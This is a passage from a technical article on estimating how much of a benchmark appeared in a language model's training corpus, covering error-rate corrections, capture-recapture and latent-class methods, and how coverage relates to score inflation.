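Changing the sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.60 changes the coverage estimate by 41 points, far more than any of the margins. A change of that size is quite possible, given how much sensitivity varies with the number of copies. If several open models give different sensitivities, the investigator should report the coverage that each implies.

If sensitivity is unknown, only the last row is safe to use, and only as a minimum. No test can flag more than 100% of the items that are present, so coverage must be at least 13.7%. Allowing for sampling error, with the false-positive rate measured on 200 absent items, lowers this minimum to about 10%. There is no useful upper limit, because a sensitivity of 0.18 would mean that every item was in the corpus.

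The minimum still depends on the false-positive rate. With sensitivity still at 0.40, a real rate of 12.6%, the lowest that Duan and colleagues measured when aiming for 5%, would lower the estimate from 37% to 20%. At a rate of 18% or more, the flagged items would give no evidence that the corpus contained any of the benchmark. An investigator therefore needs good absent items to report a minimum, but doesn't need present ones.

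### Estimates below zero and above one

The formula can give estimates below 0% or above 100%, which are impossible values for coverage. If the test had flagged 30 of the 1,000 items, the estimate would be (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.35, or −6%. With 450 flagged items, it would be 114%. Chance alone could easily produce either result. When none of the benchmark is in the corpus, estimates scatter around zero, so about half are negative. With 200 reference items of each kind, the standard error is about 5 points at zero coverage and 11 points at full coverage.

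An estimate far outside the range of 0% to 100% is a sign that the error rates do not fit the benchmark. If the test flagged 600 items, the estimate would be 157%, more than five standard errors above the maximum. Probably either the benchmark's items are easier to detect than the reference items that are in the corpus, or the test flags absent benchmark items more often than absent reference items.

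An investigator reporting one benchmark can reasonably round a slightly negative estimate up to zero and show the original figure beside it. But they should keep the negative values when averaging several benchmarks. Ten clean benchmarks might produce five estimates of −4% and five of 4%, which average zero. Rounding the negative ones up to zero would raise the average to 2%.

### INCLUDE and its contamination rates

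Researchers sometimes publish the flagged share itself as a contamination rate. One example is INCLUDE, a benchmark of questions from school, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, ran Min-K%++ on about 22,600 of the questions with four models and reported these rates:

| Model | All questions | Newly collected questions |
|---|---|---|
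| Aya-expanse-8B | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 11% |
| XGLM-7B | 17% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 25% |

Romanou and colleagues set the threshold at the value that had worked best on WikiMIA, the collection of mismatched older and newer Wikipedia pages. They did not measure the test's error rates on exam questions. If the test had a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on Llama, the 29% would correspond to coverage of 69%. At the same sensitivity, coverage would be 27% if the false-positive rate were 0.25, and zero if it were 0.29.

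A false-positive rate of 0.25 is plausible. The team took many of its new questions from PDFs and textbooks because models trained mainly on web data are less likely to have seen them. The published 25% for Llama is consistent with the corpus containing none of the new questions, in which case it is the test's false-positive rate on them. It is also consistent with the test never making a false match, in which case at least 25% of the new questions were in the corpus.

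Comparing the four models is no more reliable, because the same threshold can have different error rates on each one. WikiMIA's threshold may also suit some of the 44 languages and not others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, cites evidence that detectors trained on one language often fail on dissimilar ones.

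Comparing old and new questions within one model is more promising. Questions from earlier benchmarks make up 31.7% of the set. If the published rates are simple shares of questions, the test must have flagged about 38% of the older ones on Llama, compared with 25% of the new ones. When two groups have the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels out, and the difference in coverage is

difference in flagged shares / (*s* − *f*)

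If the gap between the rates were 0.35, 13 points would become about 36. But the older questions come from only six datasets, five of them in a single language, so their error rates may well differ from those of the new questions.

Romanou and colleagues have also held back questions in many languages for later studies of leakage. These could serve as absent reference items from the same kinds of source as the benchmark, as long as the original exams are not online. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor benchmark with more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, about 78% of them new and unpublished. A model whose training ended before the release can't have learned those new questions from the benchmark, though it may have seen the original exams.

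### The same correction in dataset usage inference

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, arrive at the same formula from a different question. They want to help the owner of a dataset estimate what fraction of it a developer used for training. They derive the correction from the same equation as Rogan and Gladen, whom they do not cite, and apply it to each item separately:

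(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *m* is 1 if the test flags the item and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, each flagged item counts as 2.71 and each unflagged item as −0.14. These values make no sense for a single item, but their average over the 1,000 items is 37%. The single-item version matters because *s* and *f* can differ between items.

Their main contribution is a way to measure the rates. They train a reference model on a random half of the dataset, together with other data, and run the presence test on that model. Because chance alone decides which items are present, this avoids the mismatches that affect other reference items. However, the investigator must imitate how the developer trained the model under study, which an outsider can seldom do for a commercial language model.

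Most of their experiments used image classifiers. In the main ones, the researchers put between 0% and 100% of a 500-image dataset into a larger training set, in steps of five percentage points. They repeated each step 30 times, averaged the distance between the estimated and true shares, and reported the average for the step with the largest error. With one reference model, this largest average error ranged from 5 to 18 points across six combinations of images and model type, compared with 9 to 48 points for the raw flagged share. With 42 reference models, it fell to between 1 and 7 points, compared with 4 to 29 for the raw flagged share.

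The 95% intervals for the 500 images were about 10 percentage points wide and contained the true share more than 90% of the time. They treat the two error rates as exact, which is a reasonable shortcut when the reference models supply hundreds or thousands of test results but would be misleading with 200 imperfectly matched exam questions.

### The experiment with GPT-2

Tong and colleagues also tried the method on text, using 50 books first published in 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-2. They treated each sentence as an item. They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on different shares of 30 of the books, always starting from the beginning of a book, along with other books. They used the remaining 20 books to help train two reference models. Each reference model also trained on half the sentences from all 30 books, split so that every sentence was in the training data of exactly one of the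 two models.

The table gives the average error in percentage points, based on 20 trials for each share.

| Share of the book used | Error of the raw flagged share | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| 40% | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 24.5 | 5.7 |

In the first row, the model had not trained on any of the book, so every flagged sentence was a false positive, and the false-positive rate averaged 33.5%. In the last row, it had trained on the whole book, so every unflagged sentence was a miss, and sensitivity averaged 75.5%. At those rates, false positives and misses cancel out only when coverage is about 58%, which is why the raw share has the smallest error in the 60% row.

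The correction reduced the error in every row, but the remaining error was largest when the model had not trained on the book. It averaged 16.8 points in that case, which is serious for an audit because a developer that had used none of the book could appear to have used a sixth of it. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate were 42 points apart, so a mistake of seven points in the false-positive rate would be enough to cause an error of that size. Both reference models had trained on half of every book, so the rates estimated from them may not apply to a book that the model had never trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error was only a third as large when the model had trained on the entire book.

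The experiment was also easier than a study of pretraining, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over a small collection. Its loss was then about 3.2 on the training text and 4.0 on other text. The difference would usually be much smaller for a large model trained on a benchmark item once among trillions of tokens. Tong and colleagues found that the estimates varied more for text than for images, and attribute this to a smaller gap between the two error rates.

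### When the easiest items to detect are also the likeliest to be present

The correction uses one sensitivity for the whole benchmark. This causes no bias if the items in the corpus are a random selection, but items with many copies online are more likely to be included and easier to detect.

Take the earlier benchmark of 300 old exam questions with 90% coverage and 700 new ones with 10%, which has an overall coverage of 34%. Suppose that the test has a sensitivity of 0.60 for the exam questions and 0.20 for the new ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 for both. On average it flags 163.5 of the exam questions and 45.5 of the new ones, or 20.9% of the benchmark. The average sensitivity across all 1,000 items is 0.32, which gives

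(0.209 − 0.05) / (0.32 − 0.05) = 59%

The estimate is 25 points too high. Tong and colleagues show that the bias equals the covariance between each item's chance of being included and its value of *s* − *f*, divided by the average of *s* − *f*. Here the covariance is 0.067 and the average is 0.27, which gives the 25 points. If the corpus mostly contained the items that were hardest to detect, the covariance would be negative and the estimate would be too low.

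Correcting each stratum separately removes the bias:

exam questions: (0.545 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 90%

new questions: (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 10%

Weighting these by the size of each stratum gives 34% again. The pooled formula would also have worked with a sensitivity of 0.52, the average over the items in the corpus, but the investigator would need to know which items those are. Correcting by stratum requires present and absent reference items for every stratum. It also leaves a margin of 12 points on the estimate for the new questions, even if both error rates are known exactly.

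Tong and colleagues tested this problem with images. They ranked the images by a standard measure of importance for training and trained the developer's model on either the most important or the least important images first. The reference models still trained on random halves. When the researchers corrected within groups of images that the test detected about equally well, the largest average error was 11 points in both cases, up from 6 points with random selection. A rival method trains reference models at each of 21 possible shares and picks the share that best fits the model under study. Its error rose from 5 points with random selection to more than 60.

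For a benchmark, the strata would have to group items by how easy they are to detect, and the number of copies online is probably the best available guide to that. Within each stratum, the items that reached the corpus may still be easier to detect than the others, so some bias is likely to remain.

### Estimating the share without knowing sensitivity

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses mixture proportion estimation, which avoids the need to measure a test's sensitivity. The method uses the full range of the test's scores and needs reference items only to show how absent items score.

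The benchmark's scores are a mixture of those from present items and those from absent ones. Suppose the investigator sorts the scores of 1,000 benchmark items into three bands and does the same for absent reference items.

| Score | Absent reference items | Benchmark items | Benchmark share / reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 45.1% | 0.75 |
| Middle | 35% | 36.9% | 1.05 |
| High | 5% | 18.0% | 3.60 |

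If the whole benchmark were absent from the corpus, about 60% of its items would have low scores, but only 45.1% do. Absent items can therefore make up at most 45.1 / 60, or 75%, of the benchmark, so coverage must be at least 25%. The smallest ratio in the last column always sets the limit on the share of absent items. The same calculation with only two bands, flagged and unflagged, gives the earlier floor of 13.7%. Dividing the scores into more bands raised the floor without requiring any information about sensitivity.

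The estimate is still a lower bound, because the figures in the table would also arise if coverage were 37% and a fifth of the present items had low scores. The method gives the exact coverage only if some band of scores contains absent items but no present ones. Łapacz and colleagues state this condition in reverse, as a range of scores that only present items reach. Such a range would not be enough, because extra present items with high scores do not reduce the ratio of 0.75 in the lowest band.

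For language models, the scores of present and absent items overlap so much that the floor may be far below the true coverage. If a detector has an AUC of 0.68, scores in each group follow a bell curve and coverage is 37%, a band covering the lower half of the absent items' scores gives a floor of only 18%. A band covering the lowest 5% raises the floor to 29%, but only about 35 of the 1,000 benchmark items fall in it, so the margin of error is 23 percentage points.

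### Absent items made by a machine

The method still needs items that are absent from the training corpus, so Łapacz and colleagues generate them. They use an image generator to redraw each picture in the dataset, keeping the general content and changing the details. This generator is of a different type from the one being tested, because a model tends to process images from its own type as if it had seen them before. When the two generators were of the same type, the estimates fell well below the true share.

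Redrawn pictures have small technical flaws that real photographs lack, and a classifier can use these flaws to tell the two sets apart. To prevent this, the researchers pass the original pictures through the generator's compression and reconstruction steps, which should give them similar flaws.

They tested the method on five image generators trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Each test used 1,000 pictures, with a known share from the training data. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for one of their four estimation techniques:

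| Generator | Real absent pictures | Redrawn pictures | Redrawn pictures, originals reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 4.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| RAR-XXL | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| VAR-30 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| DiT-RF-XL | 6.6 | 13.0 | 21.9 |

In Łapacz and colleagues' results, reconstructing the originals lowered the average error in only four of the 20 combinations of five generators and four techniques, and raised it in 15. This doesn't support their conclusion that reconstruction recovers most of the accuracy lost by using redrawn pictures. Most of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs, but for DiT-RF-XL, the only diffusion model, the error rose with every technique. Real absent pictures gave better results in most cases, so an investigator who has well-matched absent items should use them.

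The saving in computing time is much clearer. For RAR-XXL, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the whole procedure took about 42.5 minutes on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. Łapacz and colleagues estimate that training a single reference model for Tong and colleagues' method would take more than 1,500 hours on the same processor, and that training the usual five would take more than 7,500.

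They left out the case in which the developer had used none of the pictures because, they said, dataset inference already answers that question. That case is one of the most important for a benchmark, and the GPT-2 experiment had its largest error in it. With redrawn pictures and unaltered originals, the estimates were also too high when the true share was small.

Adapting the method to benchmarks would require a language model to rewrite each question. The different type of generator has no obvious counterpart, since most language models learn the same way, by predicting the next token. The rewording could also make the estimate of coverage too high. If rewritten questions look less familiar to the model than questions that were absent from the corpus, as the altered passages did in the tests by Duan and colleagues, some absent benchmark items will look present.

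Neither study estimated how much of a dataset was in a language model's pretraining corpus. Tong and colleagues worked with image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2, and Łapacz and colleagues worked only with image generators. Researchers could test such an estimate directly on OLMo 2, because anyone can search its training data. They could estimate a benchmark's coverage from the model's behaviour alone, then count the benchmark's items in the corpus and measure the error.

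## Using two tests to estimate the items both miss

Correcting the flagged share requires the test's sensitivity, which outsiders can seldom measure well, but a second presence test can help estimate it. If tests A and B make their errors independently and neither flags absent items, the items B flags are a fair sample of the items present in the corpus. The share of those items that A also flags therefore estimates A's sensitivity.

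Suppose A flags 120 of a benchmark's 500 items, B flags 90, and 60 items are on both lists. A found 60 of B's 90 items, so its sensitivity is about two-thirds. If 120 items are two-thirds of those in the corpus, about 180 are in the corpus, and coverage is 36%. The general formula is

present items ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both. The tests flagged 150 different items between them, so the estimate implies that both missed about 30.

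This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. The formula breaks down if the lists share no items, and it tends to be too high when they share only a few. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

It hardly changes the first example, where it gives 179.5. For lists of 12 and 9 items with one in common, it gives 64 instead of 108. The usual approximation for its variance is

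(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

which puts a 95% margin of about 18 items on the estimate of 180.

The margin covers only chance variation, and counts can also vary for other reasons. *A Comparative Study of Enumeration Techniques for Free-Roaming Dogs in Rural Baramati* applied both formulas to street dogs counted on seven successive days in an Indian district. Counts from the first two days gave an estimate of 219 dogs by Lincoln-Petersen and 214 by Chapman. Across all pairs of successive days, the Lincoln-Petersen estimates ranged from 124 to 254, so the choice of days mattered far more than the choice of formula.

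### Search engines as samples of the web

In the late 1990s, researchers treated search engines as samples of the web and used their overlap to estimate its size. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Search Engine Index Size* describes how Lawrence and Giles did this in 1998. They sent six engines the queries that staff at their own research institute had typed, and measured the overlap in the results. From the overlap and the engines' published sizes, they estimated that the indexable web had 320 million pages. In a later reanalysis, Dobra and others estimated about 788 million pages for the same year.

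In 1997, Bharat and Broder's *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap* sent thousands of random queries to four search engines and picked a random page from the first 100 results of each query. It then looked for that page in every engine by searching for about eight of the page's rarest words, which is a known-item search. In November, AltaVista had about half of the pages drawn from each of the other three engines. AltaVista held about 100 million pages, so if it had half of the web, the web had about 200 million.

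Bharat and Broder took the steady 50% as a sign that the engines had built their indexes independently. This is weak evidence, because engines that favoured the same kinds of page could also produce this pattern. However, they recognised that all the engines favoured well-linked pages with a lot of text, and concluded that the web was probably larger than 200 million pages.

Khabsa and Giles (2014) later applied the idea to scholarship in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, comparing Google Scholar with Microsoft Academic Search, a similar service that has since closed. They used citations because samples drawn by querying search engines are known to be biased. They chose 150 well-cited papers, ten from each of 15 fields, and in January 2013 collected every record of a document citing them. They chose papers with fewer than 1,000 citations in both services because the services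 did not display longer lists in full.

Google Scholar returned 86,870 citing records and Microsoft's service returned 41,778. Khabsa and Giles matched them by title, allowing for small differences in wording, and inspected more than 4,000 pairs by hand. Microsoft's service had 41.8% of the records in Google Scholar. If those records were a fair sample of all English-language scholarly documents on the web, Microsoft's service had 41.8% of the total. It listed 48.8 million documents, about 98% of them in English, so the total was

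0.98 × 48.8 million / 0.418 = 114 million

Based on the same data, Google Scholar held an estimated 87% of the total, or nearly 100 million English documents. About 9 million documents would then have been in neither service.

Khabsa and Giles call 114 million a lower bound because a document in one service is more likely than average to be in the other. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent samples, so the estimate is too low.

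Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues (2014), in *About the size of Google Scholar*, object that capture-recapture requires two samples from the same population, whereas these services drew on different populations. Microsoft's service held mostly articles and conference papers, while Google Scholar held a wider range. If each service had specialised in documents that the other lacked, the overlap would have been too small, and the estimate of 114 million could be too high. But strong specialisation seems unlikely, since Google Scholar had about 87% of the citing records in Microsoft's service.

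Two of their other objections are harder to answer. Google Scholar did not index files over 5 megabytes, which excluded many doctoral theses, and the overlap gives no evidence of documents that neither service could index. The size of Microsoft's service was also uncertain. Orduña-Malea and colleagues found figures between 39.9 million and 45.9 million in May 2014, and using the lowest would reduce the estimate from 114 million to about 93 million.

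### Items that both tests find easy

Presence tests have the same problem as the search engines, because almost any test detects an item more easily when the corpus contains many copies of it. Suppose a corpus contains 300 of a benchmark's items, and two tests each detect 60% of the items that are repeated often and 10% of the rare ones, with the tests independent within each group.

| Items | In the corpus | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Flagged by both |
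|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeated | 100 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Rare | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 80 | 80 | 38 |

The expected estimate is about 80 × 80 / 38, or 168, little more than half the true number. Both tests missed the same 178 items, but the formula implies only 46.

The bias would disappear if either test detected every present item equally well, even if the other did not. An investigator should therefore look for two tests that respond to different things. The likelihood ratio attack and a reproduction test may qualify, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between them. But both kinds of test detect repeated items more easily, so the correlation could be higher on a benchmark whose items vary a lot in how many copies the corpus contains.

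Dependence between two tests cannot be measured from their lists alone. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* makes the same point about lists of people. An investigator can still calculate how much a given amount of dependence would matter, as Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) recommend in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. Let *θ* be the odds that A flags a present item if B does, divided by the odds if B does not. The number of items that both tests miss is then

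*θ* × (flagged only by A) × (flagged only by B) / (flagged by both)

In the opening example, this is *θ* × 60 × 30 / 60, or 30*θ*. If the tests are independent, *θ* is 1 and the total is the original 180 items. The total rises to 210 if *θ* is 2 and to 270 if *θ* is 4. *θ* was about 3.8 for the repeated and rare items, so a total near 270 is plausible.

### Items that a test flags by mistake

False positives raise the estimate. Suppose that, in the opening example, ten items on each list are false positives and the two sets of ten do not overlap. Without them, the lists have 110 and 80 items with 60 in common, which gives an estimate of 147. The 20 false positives lengthen the lists but leave the overlap at 60, so they raise the estimate by 33, to 180.

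The error is worst when the benchmark is clean. If none of 500 items is in the corpus and two independent tests each have a false-positive rate of 5%, each test flags about 25 items, and about 1.25 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 25 × 25 / 1.25, or all 500 items in the corpus.

Investigators can correct for this if they have good absent reference items. Veterinary researchers already use an equation that allows for false positives on both tests, for example in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*. For presence tests, the share of items that both flag is

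*a*₁₂ = *c* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ + (1 − *c*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *c* is coverage, and *s* and *f* are each test's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Each test's own flagged share, *a*₁ or *a*₂, gives one more equation. If absent items supply *f*₁ and *f*₂, the three equations have three unknowns, and the solution for coverage is

*c* = *P* / (*P* + *D*)

with *P* = (*a*₁ − *f*₁)(*a*₂ − *f*₂) and *D* = *a*₁₂ − *a*₁ × *a*₂. In the opening example, a false-positive rate of 3% for both tests would reduce estimated coverage from 36% to 29%, or about 145 items. This requires no items known to be present, but the tests must be independent on absent items as well as on present ones.

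It also requires much better tests than the ones available for pretraining data. The best detector that Shi and colleagues evaluated had a sensitivity of about 0.16 at a false-positive rate of 0.05. On a benchmark of 1,000 items with 37% coverage, two independent tests that good would each flag about 91 items, with 11 in common. The simple formula would then give about 745 present items, twice the true number. The corrected formula is right on average, but it relies on the tests sharing three more items than the eight expected by chance. That difference has a margin of error of about six, so the result would be compatible with any coverage from about 16% to 100%.

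### Strata and third tests

If the tests are independent within groups of similar items, estimating each group separately removes the bias. For the repeated items, 60 × 60 / 36 gives 100, and for the rare ones, 20 × 20 / 2 gives 200, so the total is the correct 300. But the estimate for the rare items depends on an overlap of only two. An overlap of one would double it to 400, and there is a 13% chance of no overlap.

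Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, point out that this approach assumes the investigator has measured everything relevant. For a benchmark, the most relevant quantity is the number of copies in the corpus, which an outsider can only guess from the number online. Grouping by something else may not help. When Khabsa and Giles estimated their 15 fields separately, the total was 121 million, close to the original 114 million, and some of the increase came from documents that belonged to more than one field.

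A third test provides some information about dependence. Researchers usually analyse three or more lists with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is one term for each test and, optionally, one for each pair of tests that may depend on each other. Three tests make three pairs, and each pair's term can be in or out, so there are eight possible models, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains. With all three pairs included, the number of items that every test missed is

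(flagged by all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Suppose a third test, C, also catches 60% of the repeated items and 10% of the rare ones. On average, all three tests flag 21.8 items, each test flags 25.8 that the other two miss, and each pair flags 16.2 that the third misses. The formula gives an estimate of 88 items missed by all three. Adding the 148 that at least one test flagged brings the total to 236, which is much better than 168 but still well short of 300.

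The remaining error comes from an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. The model requires *θ* for any two tests to be the same whether or not the third flags the item. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much such assumptions can matter with four lists naming 4,400 civilian casualties of the 1999 Kosovo war. Two of the lists have 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common. If those two are independent, there were about 9,691 casualties. A log-linear model of all four lists, leaving out only the four-way term, gives 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer 9,691 because of how the organisations collected the names. The paper advises against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify its assumption in this way.

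### Estimating error rates without reference items

A latent-class model treats each item's true status as unknown and estimates coverage and all the error rates together. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain when this is possible. Three tests can give eight patterns of results, and because the total number of items is fixed, any seven of the counts determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: coverage, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. If the tests are independent among present items and among absent ones, the counts are enough to estimate all seven.

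Two tests are enough if the investigator has two groups of items with different coverage, such as old exam questions and newly written ones. This design, named after Hui and Walter, has six counts and six unknowns. It assumes each test has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful here because old questions usually have more copies and so are easier to detect.

Uneven repetition can also cause large errors in the three-test version. Suppose a benchmark of 500 items includes the 100 repeated and 200 rare items, so that coverage is 60%, and all three tests have a false-positive rate of 5%. A latent-class model fitted to the expected counts estimates coverage at 21%, sensitivity at 60% and the false-positive rate at 7%. The model separates the easily detected items from all the others, so it classifies nearly all the rare items as absent. It fits the counts perfectly, so checking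 the fit can't reveal the error. Testing 200 reference items known to be absent might not reveal it either, because 200 is too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 7% reliably.

Medical researchers have studied a milder form of this problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to agree on diseased patients for reasons other than the disease. Models that assumed independence usually overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests and underestimated how common the disease was. One widely used check identified the correct pair of tests in only 12.1% of the simulated data sets. In 64.9%, it wrongly indicated dependence between the other two tests.

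More flexible models can include the dependence. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that these models gave much better estimates if the researchers knew which tests depended on each other, but often failed to converge on an answer if the pattern was complex and unknown. In one of its examples, children with more tuberculosis bacteria are more likely to test positive on all three microbiological tests. Similarly, benchmark items with more copies in the corpus are probably more likely to test positive on every presence test, which would make every pair of these tests dependent.

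Coverage is also hard to estimate when it is low. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that estimates could be very unreliable when few people had the disease and the researchers did not know anyone's true status. It is therefore still worth finding reference items known to be absent from the corpus when a benchmark may be almost clean.

### Two models instead of two tests

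Both lists of flagged items need to come from the same model. If an investigator ran one test on two models instead, the arithmetic would be the same, but the lists would come from two different corpora, so the result would not be the coverage of either.

Suppose that 300 of a benchmark's 500 items are on web pages that developers can collect. One model's corpus contains a random 180 of them and the other's a random 150. A test with a sensitivity of 50% and no false positives flags 90 items on the first model and 75 on the second, with 22.5 in common on average. The formula gives

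90 × 75 / 22.5 = 300

This is the number of items available on the web. Bharat and Broder likewise estimated the size of the web, and they had to know AltaVista's size first.

Even as an estimate of how many items are on the web, 300 is reliable only if the two developers collected their data independently. Bharat and Broder warned that search engines might start from the same pages or choose links by the same rules. AI developers' data may overlap for a similar reason, since many of them use Common Crawl. If both corpora contained the same 180 items, the test would flag 90 on each model, with 45 in common, and the estimate would drop to 180 even though the number of items on the web had not changed.

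The lengths of the two lists do not show which corpus has higher coverage either. A larger model generally memorises more, so the test may flag more items for it even if both corpora contain the same number of benchmark items.

Comparing two models can measure coverage if they share a corpus, as Pythia models of different sizes do. The items detected in each model are then samples from the same set of benchmark items in the corpus. But the models probably memorise many of the same repeated items, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

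## What coverage says about benchmark scores

A librarian who learns that a database holds 62% of the literature on a subject can decide whether to rely on it. An evaluator who learns that 40% of a benchmark was in a model's training corpus still doesn't know whether the model's score is too high. That depends on how much the model gained from those items:

inflation = coverage × average gain on present items

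The gain is the model's accuracy on the benchmark items in the training corpus minus the accuracy it would have had on them if the corpus had not contained them. At 40% coverage, a gain of one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the benchmark score, while a gain of 45 points adds 18.

By the same formula, inflation cannot exceed coverage if copies help only with the items they match, because the gain on those items cannot exceed 100 points. The limit is lower for a strong model. If a model would have answered 90% of the items in the corpus correctly anyway, copies can add at most 4 points to its score at 40% coverage.

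### How much copies raise a score

To measure how much a model gains from training on benchmark questions, researchers can insert a random selection of them into its training data and compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with a mix of seven benchmarks. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers had recommended to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

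| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

For the largest model, four copies raised accuracy by more than 15 points, and 144 copies raised it by 43. At 40% coverage, those gains would inflate the score by about 6 and 17 points.

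Developers now train models on far more text per parameter, nearly 1,900 tokens in the case of Llama 3 8B. More text weakens the effect of each copy. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter but no measurable amount at 300. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 140 tokens per parameter. Four copies added about one point and 144 copies added 19. At 40% coverage with four copies of each item, inflation would be about 0.4 points for this model and about 6 for another of nearly the same size.

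The effect weakens because a model loses some of what it learned as training continues. Bordt and colleagues also added questions from four benchmarks, four times each, to the training of a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the increase disappeared. The loss seems to depend on new text, because a small model that kept training on the same 100 million tokens never lost the whole effect.

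Experiments differ on which copies have the most effect. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training, whereas in the Hubble experiment, copies confined to the last quarter of training left the strongest traces. Early copies had the least effect in both.

Small gains are hard to measure by comparing separate models. The Hubble models come in pairs, one trained with the inserted texts and one without. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that the two largest models trained on 500 billion tokens differed by 2.2 points in average accuracy even on questions absent from both training sets. A difference of that size could easily obscure a one-point gain from a single copy.

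### Tasks that require a written solution

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but to benefit from a memorised mathematics solution it may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens without a mistake. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, models scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum.

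These gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and they were smaller for problems with long solutions. They also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. But these models were too small to solve such problems on their own, and a capable model might need to remember only one useful step.

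Studies conflict on the effects of later training. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the test solutions became more probable for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but less probable for those that had seen more. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning widened the contaminated model's lead. Reinforcement learning also improved scores on an uncontaminated benchmark, so part of its benefit was real. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that later training will either remove score inflation or preserve it.

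### Gains on items that were never copied

The formula assumes that copies help only with the items they match. This was mostly true in the Hubble experiment. Wei and colleagues found that inserting some of a benchmark's questions generally didn't help with the others, and that training on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help with the originals.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. On MuSR's murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. On MBPP's programming tasks, it rose by 8.7 points on the half with near-duplicates and by 7.2 on the other half. On ZebraLogic's puzzles, the near-duplicates barely helped, and one kind made the model worse.

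If absent items gain too, the formula needs another term:

inflation = *c* × *g* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is coverage, *g* is the average gain on present items and *h* is the average gain on absent ones. For MBPP the total is 0.5 × 8.7 + 0.5 × 7.2, or about 8 points. An evaluator who compared the two halves would see a difference of only 1.5 points and conclude that little was wrong. The limit on inflation no longer holds either, because even a benchmark with low coverage could gain a lot through *h*.

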